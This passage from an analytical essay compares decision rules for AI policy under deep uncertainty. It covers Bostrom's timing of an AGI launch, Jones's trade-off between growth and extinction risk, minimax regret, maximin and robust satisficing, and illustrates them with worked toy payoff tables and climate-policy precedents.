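The paper's practical advice comes from a model that separates the time before AGI exists from a pause between building it and deploying it widely. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the actual system, then slow down as they use up the easier improvements. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and research cuts the risk by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for just under four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% from then on. The best pause lasts about nine months if the risk today is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%.

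If people could also speed up AGI development, then at either of those risks they should build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch it, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The cap removes the reason to hurry. Consider the 20% case with life expectancy after the launch lowered to 60 years, the discount rate still at 3%, and no risk aversion or gain in quality of life. The same equations then put the best launch date about seven years away, after a pause of almost two years. Bringing AGI forward gains nothing, because after the first burst of progress, safety research cuts the risk by the same 5% a year as before AGI.

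The advice also depends on the burst of progress, which nobody has yet observed, and on being able to hold a finished AGI safely. In the model, AI can cause extinction only at launch. Bostrom considers a world that becomes more dangerous during the pause, for example because of new biological weapons. If the death rate doubles, the nine-month pause shrinks to less than four months. But that version still leaves out the possibility that the AGI escapes or someone steals it.

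The length of a fixed pause doesn't depend on what people learn during it. Bostrom therefore adds imperfect safety tests, which more dangerous systems are more likely to fail. In one scenario, the tests move the average launch from 1.5 to 3 years after AGI arrives and lower the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, they bring the launch forward by about two years and raise the risk slightly, because systems that keep passing no longer have to wait.

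The best launch date also differs between people. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch. Bostrom thinks a government that gives extra weight to the worst off would choose an earlier date than these figures suggest.

### When a pause does harm

All these calculations assume that someone can choose a date and that waiting has no side effects. Bostrom warns that real pauses might backfire. A pause that comes too early could look pointless and make people less willing to stop later. One that exempts national security could push the work into military programmes with less oversight. Developers might move to less careful countries. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI capabilities could jump suddenly and more dangerously when it ends. A temporary ban could also become permanent, or need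 such strict enforcement that it pushes the world towards totalitarianism.

He considers a pause least risky when the leading developer uses its own lead to pause, since such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months. A government moratorium can last longer, which means it can also last too long. An international ban leaves fewer places for the work to continue, which also makes it the most likely to become permanent.

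Bostrom gives no probabilities for these failures, so his list can't show that pauses do more harm than good. But a short pause has little room for error. In the case with a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress, waiting eight months lowers the risk to 18.6%. If the pause's side effects added two percentage points, the risk would be 20.6%, higher than with an immediate launch.

### The people the model leaves out

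The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, commenting on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objected that a count of life years leaves out other things people want. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that he would not defend the person-affecting stance as correct, but that it might be part of a better view, and that complicated ethical questions may have to be studied one part at a time. He added that concern for children favours waiting but concern for parents favours hurrying, and that AI could help people understand the world, which is already full of devices they find mystifying. He left the wish for humanity to survive to a separate analysis, which he may never write.

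Another commenter argued that existing people do care about future generations, citing policies on climate change and nuclear waste. Bostrom replied that governments spend far less on these than on the current population, and often leave their successors large debts. He added that his own earlier papers counted all possible future people, which is even further from how governments decide. This is a fair defence of studying the stance. But a government can favour living people without being indifferent to extinction, and it could justify leaving the loss of future generations out of a policy only if it were indifferent.

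Including them can change the best wait from months to decades. Suppose that only humanity's survival matters, that dangers other than AI would end it with a probability of 0.1% a year, and that a successful launch would remove those dangers. If these extinction rates replace ordinary death rates, Bostrom's formula gives a best wait of 29 years in the case where he found eight months. If the other dangers amount to 1% a year, the best wait is about eight years.

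Kulveit also expected people to quote the paper as support for speeding up AI while ignoring its assumptions. Bostrom called that plausible and said the same was true of much of his other work. The paper states that its analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

### Faster growth against the risk of extinction

Jones starts with an AI that raises a society's consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Consumption in the United States has grown by 2% a year over the past 150 years. The society should keep using the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 here. In the United States today the value is about 6, since a typical estimate puts a year of life at $250,000 and average yearly consumption is about $40,000.

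As people become richer, they have more to lose by dying and gain less from further consumption, so the value of a year of life rises. How quickly it rises depends on the utility function, which converts consumption *c* into well-being *u*:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ) / (1 − γ)

The constant *ū* makes life better than death. The curvature γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, the formula becomes *ū* + log *c*, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The value of a year of life then reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, the value reaches 10 after consumption rises by 57%, so the society should stop after 4.5 years, at a total extinction risk of 4%.

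If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio is 5, which is already below 6, so the society should never start, whichever of these curvatures is right. Jones says he made up both risks for illustration. More generally, the AI is worth using only if its yearly risk is below a sixth of the growth it brings. The limit is about 1.7% for an AI that adds 10% a year and about 0.17% for one that adds 1%.

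For any γ above 1, well-being cannot exceed *ū*. If γ is 2 and consumption is measured in units of today's American average, *ū* is 7 and current well-being is 6. Even infinite wealth from AI would therefore make a year of life only one-sixth better.

### Longer lives matter more than wealth

In a second model, the society faces the whole extinction risk at once, when it adopts the AI. Jones compares growth of 10% a year with a *singularity*, meaning an immediate jump to infinite consumption. He also considers AI that halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the largest acceptable risk in each case. The first two rows of results are not in the paper but follow from its equation, with growth capped at 3%, one percentage point above normal. The second row also assumes that AI lowers the death rate to 0.95%, which adds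 about five years of life.

| Effect of AI | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3% growth | 6.5% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| 3% growth, five more years of life | 9.3% | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| 10% growth | 35.0% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth, life expectancy doubled | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Singularity | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Singularity, life expectancy doubled | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points, while doubling life expectancy raises it by 24. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra wealth does, and they directly offset the years that people might lose through extinction. For anyone who accepts a γ of 2 or more, the acceptable risk therefore depends more on how far AI could improve medicine than on how far it could raise consumption.

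This model includes no option to wait, but Jones notes that delay may be best while safety work can still lower the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, and γ is 2. If AI brings 10% growth but does not lengthen lives, the risk becomes acceptable after about 7 years. With growth capped at 3%, this takes about 18 years. If AI brings 10% growth and also doubles life expectancy, the risk is acceptable from the start. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to include pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in his code. In the corrected version, pausing was best for some parameter values.

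When Jones gives future generations more weight in his model, the acceptable risk of a singularity with γ at 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings only wealth. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because longer lives benefit every later generation too. The 91% also reflects his choice of discount rate. Once he allows for births and deaths, the rate is 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it, so a constant stream of well-being is worth eleven times as much with AI. In a simpler example without discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

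Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person has the same chance of dying in both cases. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and that counting it as worse could lower the acceptable risk.

### If a ceiling lowers the danger too

The capped figures above reduce what AI can do for people but leave the danger unchanged. This would fit a world where AI can help someone make a deadly pathogen but can't speed up clinical trials. However, a ceiling might well lower the danger too. Jones points out that AI seems most likely to threaten humanity in the same circumstances where it could transform living standards.

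If the danger falls far enough, the case for delay disappears again. Suppose that a successful launch adds one year of life and safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year. In Bostrom's model, it is then best to launch at once if the risk is below about 0.5%, and to wait about seven years if it is 1%, but nobody can estimate the risk precisely enough to distinguish the two. A cap on benefits alone favours delay, but the effect of lower danger helps explain why Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions in a bounded world, where they expect AI to be less dangerous too. They also count harms from restriction that neither model includes.

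A strategist who doesn't know which world they are in has to average over both. Suppose that in an unbounded world a launch carries a 20% risk and success brings 1,400 years of life, so launching immediately is worth 1,080 more expected years per person than never launching. In a bounded world, let the risk be 0.1% and let success add one year, for a gain of about 0.96 years. Even if the probability *p* of the unbounded world is only 0.01, that world contributes 10.8 years to the average, compared with about 0.95 from the bounded one.

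## Choosing the option with the smallest possible regret

Averaging payoffs over both worlds requires a value for *p*, which advisers may never agree on, but minimax regret requires only the payoffs. An option's *regret* in a given world is the best payoff available in that world minus the option's own payoff there. The strategist calculates it before choosing an option.

In the toy example, Spread is the best option in the bounded world, at +20. Restrict is worth −10 there, so its regret is 20 − (−10) = 30. In the unbounded world, Restrict is the best option, at +40, and Spread is worth −60, so the regret of Spread is 40 − (−60) = 100. The strategist fills in the other cells the same way and notes the largest number in each row.

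| Option | Regret in bounded world | Regret in unbounded world | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Restrict | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Spread | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Prepare | 15 | 25 | 25 |

*Minimax regret* means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is Prepare. A strategist who follows this rule would choose Prepare whatever they believed about the capability ceiling, whereas one who maximises expected value would choose it only if *p* were between 1/6 and 3/8. Prepare has some regret in both worlds, although officials might call it a "no-regret" policy because it helps in both.

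The rule sometimes ends in a tie. If Restrict lost only 5 in the bounded world, its largest regret would also be 25, and the strategist would need some other reason to choose. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) shows that in some medical problems, many ways of choosing a treatment tie for the smallest maximum regret.

### Regret compared with the worst case

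*Maximin* is a simpler rule that also requires no probabilities. The strategist picks the option whose worst payoff is highest. The worst payoffs are 0 for doing nothing, −10 for Restrict, −60 for Spread and +5 for Prepare, so maximin also leads to Prepare.

Maximin and minimax regret would recommend different options if Prepare were slightly wasteful in the bounded world, with a payoff of −1 instead of +5. A maximin strategist would then do nothing, giving up a gain of 15 in the unbounded world to avoid a loss of 1 in the bounded one. The regrets of Prepare would be 21 and 25, so a strategist who minimises the largest regret would still choose it.

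The statistician Abraham Wald studied maximin in a 1950 book. Savage reviewed the book a year later, objected to maximin's pessimism and proposed what became minimax regret, as Dominitz and Manski recount in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A recent economics paper, *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021), also describes maximin as unreasonably pessimistic, and minimax regret as a reasonable choice for people who find it hard to settle on credences.

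For a more realistic example, suppose an existing drug cures between 50% and 60% of patients, and a new one cures between 40% and 90%. A maximin planner gives everyone the existing drug, because its worst-case cure rate is 50% rather than 40%. But the existing drug could be as much as 40 percentage points worse than the new one, while the new one could be at most 20 points worse than the existing one. A minimax-regret planner would therefore choose the new drug, or split patients between the two if possible.

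Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, has long defended the rule. In *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) he starts from the widely accepted principle that nobody should choose an option if another is at least as good in every possible world and better in some. Beyond that, he thinks, there is no clearly best way to choose. He recommends minimax regret because an option's largest regret measures how far it could fall short of the best, so the option with the smallest maximum regret is "uniformly nearest to optimal". *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) restates the point for doctors, saying that a way of choosing treatments with a small maximum regret is close to the best in every possible world.

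The option with the smallest maximum regret may still fall far short of the best possible result. In the toy example, that option is Prepare, which achieves only 15 of a possible 40 in the unbounded world.

Manski's case is stronger when he compares regret with how medical researchers usually decide. In a standard trial, they keep the existing treatment unless the evidence against it is strong. They accept a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the two treatments differ, but a 10% to 20% chance of missing a real difference. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) objects that nothing in the theory justifies these percentages, and that they ignore how much patients lose from each kind of mistake. Regret accounts for these losses by multiplying the chance of a mistake by the loss it would cause. A 5% chance of losing 40 years of life counts as 2 years, and a 20%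 chance of losing 3 years counts as 0.6.

Narayanan and Kapoor, for political reasons, place the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict AI. A similar complaint applies here, because this treats mistakenly restricting AI as worse than mistakenly permitting it before anyone has compared the harm each would do.

### When an option nobody chose changes the choice

Suppose the strategist learns that wide release is impossible and removes Spread from the list.

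| Option | Regret in bounded world | Regret in unbounded world | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| Restrict | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Prepare | 0 | 25 | 25 |

The choice switches from Prepare to Restrict, although the strategist was never going to choose Spread and the other payoffs haven't changed. Spread had the best payoff in the bounded world, +20. Without it, the best payoff there is Prepare's +5, so Restrict's regret in that world falls from 30 to 15.

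Many theorists regard this as a serious flaw because they think a choice between two options should not depend on whether a third, rejected option is available. This condition is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Savage's 1954 theorem assumes it implicitly, by assuming that a person has one fixed ranking of every pair of options. The mathematician John Milnor made it an explicit condition in "Games Against Nature", a paper from the same year that compared rules for choosing without probabilities. Minimax regret fails the condition, whereas maximin satisfies it. But minimax regret satisfies another of Milnor's conditions, which maximin fails, and no rule satisfies them all.

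People could exploit this flaw. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that if an option is best in at least one world, adding a suitable new option can make it the minimax-regret choice. If the toy example had a fifth option worth +120 in the bounded world and −200 in the unbounded one, its largest regret would be 240, so nobody using the rule would choose it. But adding it would raise every other option's regret in the bounded world, to 100 for Spread and 115 for Prepare. Spread would become the choice, although it previously had by far the largest regret. An official who wanted wide release could therefore get it by adding a worse proposal to the agenda.

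Defenders of the rule reply that regret measures missed opportunities, so it should depend on which opportunities existed. A doctor who prescribes the second-best drug has let the patient down only if the best one was in stock. Similarly, once wide release is impossible, choosing Restrict no longer means giving up the benefits of wide release, so the strategist has a reason to reconsider.

This answer is reasonable when an option is no longer available. It also means that two people with the same beliefs and values may have to support different policies. A developer who could publish a model has Spread on the list and should choose Prepare, while a regulator who cannot order anyone to publish should choose Restrict. The answer helps less with the reckless fifth option, because a government could carry it out, so the strategist would need some other reason to leave it off the list.

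Adding an option does not always change the choice among the existing ones. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) replaces independence with a weaker condition, which requires only that this choice stay the same when the added options are never strictly the best in any world. Minimax regret can satisfy this condition. For example, the strategist can add or drop "do nothing" freely, because it is never the best option and so regret is never measured against it. A strategist who first lists the best feasible policy for each world can then add further options without changing how the existing ones compare.

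### The list of possible worlds

The strategist must also decide which worlds to list, and the method takes no account of how likely each one is. Suppose the strategist adds a world in which AI advances even faster than in the unbounded one. Restrict is worth +60 there, Spread −90 and Prepare +20. Prepare's largest regret rises to 40 while Restrict's stays at 30, so the choice switches to Restrict, even if the chance of such a world is one in a billion.

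We can add a fourth world, in which limits on AI help a government make its rule permanent. Restrict is worth −60 there, Spread +10 and Prepare +5.

| Option | Bounded | Unbounded | Faster still | Permanent rule | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | 20 | 40 | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| Restrict | 30 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Spread | 0 | 100 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Prepare | 15 | 25 | 40 | 5 | 40 |

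Prepare is the choice again, so a strategist can change the result by adding another imagined world to the list. Expected value gives less weight to less probable worlds. Under minimax regret, the only way to keep improbable worlds from changing the result is to leave them off the list, which requires a rough idea of their probability.

Dominitz and Manski consider expected value, maximin and minimax regret equally reasonable, and think intelligence matters most in drawing up a realistic list of possible worlds. People whose list is too short show what Manski calls *incredible certitude*, a strong belief without a credible basis, while those whose list is too long are ignoring evidence they have. Dominitz and Manski admit that they cannot define "realistic" precisely. Even a careful list can leave out a possibility that nobody has thought of, and *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories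 are Underdetermined* concedes that decision theory does not attempt to deal with that problem.

### Could a superintelligence draw up a better list?

Dominitz and Manski doubt that AI systems built like today's will do this better than people, because some gaps in the evidence remain however much data they collect. For example, fewer than 1.4% of the people approached for an American election poll in May 2024 responded, and 54.4% of those supported Donald Trump. If the pollster assumes nothing about the people who didn't respond, Trump's support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Approaching ten times as many people wouldn't narrow that range if the response rate stayed the same. The pollster can narrow it only by finding a different kind of data or by making an assumption, such as that people who don't respond have much the same views as people who do.

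Minimax regret lets the pollster make a prediction without that assumption. If the penalty for an error grows with its square, the prediction with the smallest maximum regret is the middle of the range, or about 50%. The range is so wide that this prediction gives almost no information about who will win, but reporting it is more honest than reporting 54.4% as if the missing answers did not matter.

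Medicine has a similar gap, since nobody can observe what would have happened if a patient had taken the other drug. Dominitz and Manski report that machine-learning researchers usually fill in missing data by assuming it resembles the data they have. They found no published work in the field that used weaker assumptions and accepted a range of answers. They therefore see no sign that the current kind of AI will surpass people at this task, though they say a future kind might.

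If Dominitz and Manski are right, missing evidence could limit AI's ability even if its reasoning keeps improving. Success in mathematics would not disprove this, because mathematics does not depend on missing survey answers. But the limit may be less strict for an AI system that could contact the people who did not respond, or run its own medical trials, because it would obtain the different kind of data that Dominitz and Manski say is needed. How strict the limit is would then depend partly on how much power people give the system. Their paper does not apply minimax regret to the choice between AI policies.

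### A precedent from climate policy

In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026), climate researchers applied the rule to a problem with no agreed odds. They combined five projections of population and economic growth, two climate models, two estimates of what cutting emissions would cost, and five estimates of the damage from warming into 100 models, and treated each as a possible world. They worked out the best schedule of emission cuts for each world, then tested every schedule in every world and calculated the regret for each of the 10,000 combinations.

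The schedule with the smallest maximum regret reaches net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. About 80% of the schedules reach net zero later, and 30% only after 2100. Giving every model equal weight and maximising the average result instead delays net zero by nearly thirty years. Under the minimax-regret schedule, the peak temperature averages 2.2°C above pre-industrial levels and does not exceed 2.6°C in any of the 100 worlds. Across all 10,000 combinations, the average peak is 2.6°C and the highest is 5°C.

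Faster cuts do better because emitting too much causes more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the ideal amount causes on average four times as much regret as emitting 500 billion tonnes less, and the largest regret is about fifteen times as large. Minimizing the average regret instead of the largest gives a nearly identical schedule until 2050.

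The study largely avoids the problem of the rejected option. Its list already contains the best schedule for every model, so adding another would not change the regret of any schedule on the list, though the new one could have a smaller maximum regret than any of the original 100. The choice of models matters more. The largest regrets come from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth, an assumption in only one of the five damage estimates. A strategist who found that estimate implausible would drop 20 of the 100 models and might well accept slower cuts. Rennels and colleagues also fix every schedule from the start, although in practice governments would adjust as they learned more.

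An AI strategist who wanted to copy this method would have no equivalent of the 100 climate models. Those models disagree, but each gives a numerical estimate of a policy's outcome, and researchers have checked parts of them against historical records. For AI, someone would first have to estimate what a licensing law would do if AI capabilities level off, and what it would do if they don't.

### The worst case as a guide to regulation

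Tokson (2024) argues more directly for maximin in AI policy. His paper, *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on unreliable probabilities. Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, argues that if a technology brings a more than trivial risk of catastrophe, policymakers should choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome, without waiting until they can measure the risk. He points out that governments already regulate pandemics, climate change and genetic modification without exact odds.

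He also thinks the odds are easier to estimate than Narayanan and Kapoor claim. In his view, people can separately estimate the chances that someone builds a superintelligence, that it acts against human interests, and that a species in our position dies out, then multiply the results. As evidence, he cites AI's record in games and tests, systems that have already misbehaved, and species that people have driven to extinction. These comparisons make a forecast easier to criticise, but the product of three rough guesses is still rough. Tokson also cites a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. The median AI expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3%.

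Maximin's recommendation depends on how the strategist measures outcomes. The toy example measures payoffs as improvements on doing nothing, and on that measure maximin favors Prepare. Tokson's wording suggests total outcomes. Suppose the unbounded world is 100 points worse for everyone before any policy takes effect. The totals there are −100 for doing nothing, −60 for Restrict, −160 for Spread and −85 for Prepare, so Restrict now has the best worst case. Regrets stay the same, because subtracting the same amount from every payoff in a world preserves the differences between them. Minimax regret therefore satisfies Milnor's condition that such a shift should not affect the choice, while maximin fails it.

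With these totals, a maximin strategist would choose Restrict even if it lost 59 points in the bounded world instead of 10. The philosopher John Rawls, who made maximin famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), thought it made most sense when people cannot rely on any probabilities, they care little about gains above what the rule guarantees them, and the other options could lead to outcomes they can hardly accept. Stephen Gardiner later used these three conditions to defend precaution about climate change, and added that the threat must be realistic.

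Advanced AI may well meet the last of Rawls's conditions, but it is hard to see how it meets the condition about gains. Bostrom and Jones both find that people could accept considerable risks if AI greatly lengthened their lives, so avoiding the worst case might mean giving up something they value very much. If precautions require almost no sacrifice, nobody needs maximin to justify them.

Soon after Rawls's book appeared, economists also objected that only someone with an infinite fear of risk would follow maximin. The objection fails when people truly have no probabilities, because they then have no small probability to exaggerate. But such complete ignorance is rare. If regulators know that the chance of a disaster is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, under maximin they would act exactly as they would if it were between 10% and 90%. Maximin also works poorly when there are many dangers.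 A government that spent whatever it took to remove one possible catastrophe might have nothing left for the next, or for serious harms that are almost certain.

These objections still allow precaution when the worst case is far worse than the alternatives and avoiding it requires giving up fairly little. Tokson's own example meets both conditions. He supports SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. The bill was closer to Prepare than to a strict limit on who may build AI, which would be much harder to justify with his argument.

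When people can agree on a range for *p* but not on a single figure, they can use a version of the rule that Manski mentions. They calculate each option's average regret at every credence in the range, then pick the option whose highest average is lowest. With two advisers who put *p* at 0.05 and 0.65, the average regret of Restrict is 30(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 0.05, where it is 28.5. The average regret of Prepare is 15 + 10*p*, which is highest at *p* = 0.65, where it is 21.5, so Prepare is the choice. If new evidence led the more sceptical adviser to raise 0.05 to 0.3, Restrict's highest average would fall to 21 and it would narrowly become the choice.

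Tokson, Bostrom, Jones, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not calculate regrets in the works discussed here, but other AI strategists may have calculated them.

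## Choosing what works acceptably in every world

Under minimax regret, a single imagined world can determine the choice if the regret there is large enough. Any single world has less influence in *Robust Decision Making*. Analysts test every option in hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, find out where it fails, and look for an option that does acceptably well in most of them. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute, developed the method around 2000 for long-term problems where people don't agree on the odds.

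Planners had been writing scenarios by hand for decades, but few people can work through more than two or three in detail. With a computer they can try thousands, so they can start with a policy and search for futures where it would fail, instead of having to predict the future first and then design a policy for it.

### Searching for the futures where a policy fails

In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) explain the procedure through an early study by David Robalino and Lempert. Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments should cut greenhouse gas emissions with a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology, or both. They built a model in which many simulated energy users make their own choices. Those choices affect the economy and government policy, which then affect the users' later choices.

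Measurements fix some of the model's inputs, such as the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide in the air (about 280 parts per million). For others, such as how strongly energy costs affect economic growth, the evidence gives only a range. There were far too many possible combinations to run, so a search program selected 1,611 to represent them. Robalino and Lempert then identified the five inputs that mattered most to the decision, varied those, and held the rest at their average values. They calculated the regret of each policy in every resulting future.

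They found that a tax with subsidies can beat a tax alone if energy users have different preferences and either the technology brings increasing returns as its use grows or people learn about it by adopting it. A government can investigate those conditions more easily than it can estimate the odds of 1,611 futures. In the last step, analysts search the combinations they left out for counterexamples. If they find any, they can add a new policy to the list or narrow the range of plausible futures, then rerun the test.

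Much of this method is for understanding a problem before choosing. Lempert and his colleagues say that it reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for decision makers to think about, and does not identify the best strategy. For the choice itself, they recommend maximising expected value when the odds are well known. When the odds are not known, they prefer the option that does well enough across the widest range of futures, a rule called *robust satisficing*. Satisficing means accepting something good enough instead of holding out for the best.

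A strategist could apply the same procedure to Prepare. Its payoff of +15 in the unbounded world covers many possible courses of events. Simulations might show that monitoring works if AI takes years to pass human ability, but fails if it takes weeks, because officials receive the warning too late. The strategist could then add a duty to report before a large training run begins, and test the revised option.

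### How good is good enough?

To turn "good enough in most futures" into a formula, the strategist needs a set of futures, a weight for each, and a threshold *t*. An option's score is the total weight of the futures in which its payoff is at least *t*, and the strategist chooses the option with the highest score.

Mogensen and Thorstad focus on a version that uses credences instead of futures. The strategist lists every credence that the evidence does not rule out. An option's score is the share of those credences at which its expected value is at least *t*. Suppose the evidence rules out no value of *p* from 0 to 1, and equal stretches of that range count equally. Restrict's expected value is 50*p* − 10, which is at least 5 when *p* is at least 0.3, so its score with a threshold of 5 is 70%. The last column shows how often each option is the best of the four.

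| Option | Score, *t* = 0 | Score, *t* = 5 | Score, *t* = 10 | Share of credences at which it is best |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Restrict | 80% | 70% | 60% | 62.5% |
| Spread | 25% | 19% | 12.5% | 17% |
| Prepare | 100% | 100% | 50% | 21% |

With a threshold of 5, Prepare wins easily. With a threshold of 10, Restrict wins, and the switch from Prepare to Restrict happens at 8.75. The strategist no longer has to choose a value for *p*, but the result now depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0, doing nothing ties with Prepare, although Prepare is better at every credence.

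Lempert and his colleagues seem to leave the threshold to the decision-maker, but some industries have agreed on one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable.

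The companies that build the most advanced AI mostly set capability thresholds instead, deciding in advance how capable a model must be before they add safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues point out that these thresholds show that harm is possible, but often leave out other factors that affect its likelihood, such as who wants to attack and how. A strategist therefore cannot take a value for *t* from the companies' policies.

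### A vote among credences

Mogensen and Thorstad compare the rule to an election in which each credence is a voter, which helps explain its appeal. They observe that several other rules for people with a range of credences depend on only one or two of them. One such rule ranks options by their lowest expected value. Suppose two tax policies do equally well in a textbook economy and equally badly in one full of market failures, but the first does much better in the economies in between. Ranking by lowest expected value treats the policies as equal, although most of the voters would prefer the first.

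The last column of the table is like an ordinary election, in which each voter supports one favourite. The management scientist Martin Starr proposed this rule in 1966, and Lempert names it as an inspiration. Restrict wins with 62.5%. But similar options can split the vote. Mogensen and Thorstad imagine an electorate in which 60% prefer a tax combined with subsidies and 40% prefer a tax alone. If two versions of the combined policy are on the ballot and its supporters divide evenly between them, the tax alone wins. Restrict could lose in the same way if officials drafted four slightly different licensing laws, each the best over a quarter of Restrict's range. Each law would get about 16%, and Prepare would win with 21%.

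The columns with thresholds work like approval voting, in which each voter supports every acceptable candidate. Voters who approve of one licensing law will usually approve of the other three, so the four laws do not split the vote. This matters for policy because anyone can divide a proposal into any number of versions.

The protection fails if the threshold depends on which options are available. In Robust Decision Making it usually does, because analysts tend to define "acceptable" as having small regret. Suppose the strategist in the toy example accepts any regret up to 20. Each of the four options then passes in exactly one of the two worlds, so they all tie. If Spread becomes unavailable, Restrict passes in both worlds and wins alone. Minimax regret has the same problem of the rejected option.

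Lempert and his colleagues favor judging policies by regret because leaders want choices that will not look foolish afterwards. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed threshold, especially where the aim is to avoid catastrophe. If the planet became too hot for life and no policy could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret despite the catastrophe. AI companies face a similar problem when they judge a new model by how much risk it adds compared with their last model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that each step can then look small while the total risk keeps growing.

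### Two challenges to the rule

Mogensen and Thorstad's first challenge is that the rule may rely on the probabilities it was supposed to avoid. To say that 70% of credences support Restrict, the strategist must weight each credence. If the weight is the probability that the credence is correct, the strategist can average the credences into a single one. In the toy example that average is 0.5, at which Restrict, not Prepare, has the highest expected value.

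They suggest replying that the weights are probabilities only if exactly one of the credences is correct. Some philosophers hold that when evidence is thin, even a perfectly rational person would have a range of credences, and no single value within it would be the right one. On that view, the weights would measure how broad an option's support is, much as we can count the members of a committee without assuming one of them must be right.

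Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure how many people this will persuade, and they note that writers on deep uncertainty often describe the odds as "unknown", which suggests that correct odds exist. The reply also doesn't work for the more common version of the rule, which counts futures. Exactly one future will happen, so counting futures equally amounts to treating them as equally likely. Suppose an analyst sets the threshold at 20 and lists nine versions of the unbounded world and one of the bounded world, with the same payoffs as before. Restrict passes in nine of the ten futures and Spread passes in one. With nine bounded worlds and one unbounded world, the scores reverse. Simulating more futures doesn't help if the analyst's choice of inputs favours one kind of world.

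This is a serious objection to choosing by score. It applies much less to the earlier part of the method, where analysts describe the conditions under which a policy fails, because that doesn't require weights.

The second challenge is to explain why anyone should settle for good enough. The economist Herbert Simon recommended satisficing to people who meet their options one at a time, such as someone selling a house, because searching further takes time and effort. A strategist who already knows all the options saves no time or effort by ignoring the best one. The philosopher Michael Slote argued that settling for less can still be reasonable. For example, a dying man in a fairy tale may wish for his family to be comfortable, although he could have wished for them to be rich. But a government that reasoned this way could choose a climate policy that met its targets in most futures over one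 that did better in every future. Mogensen and Thorstad would prevent this by first using the rule to narrow the options, then using other criteria to choose among those left.

The obstacle they consider strongest remains. Approval voting may be better than ordinary voting, but other voting methods need no threshold. One such method compares the options in pairs. If *p* can be anywhere from 0 to 1, Restrict beats Prepare at 62.5% of credences and Spread at 77%, so most voters prefer it to each of the others, although Prepare wins the approval vote with a threshold of 5. If *p* can only be between 0.05 and 0.65, the range between the two advisers, Prepare wins every comparison. A threshold is therefore easiest to defend when it marks a real difference, such as whether a society can recover from a disaster.

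Mogensen and Thorstad note that nobody can yet know whether people who use this method make better decisions, because the method is too new and the policies it deals with take too long to show results.

### A method that AI researchers have hardly tried

Some people want to use these tools for AI. *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a series on the Effective Altruism Forum, introduces AI governance researchers to computer models of society and technology, and to ways of finding policies that serve several goals without relying on a single forecast.

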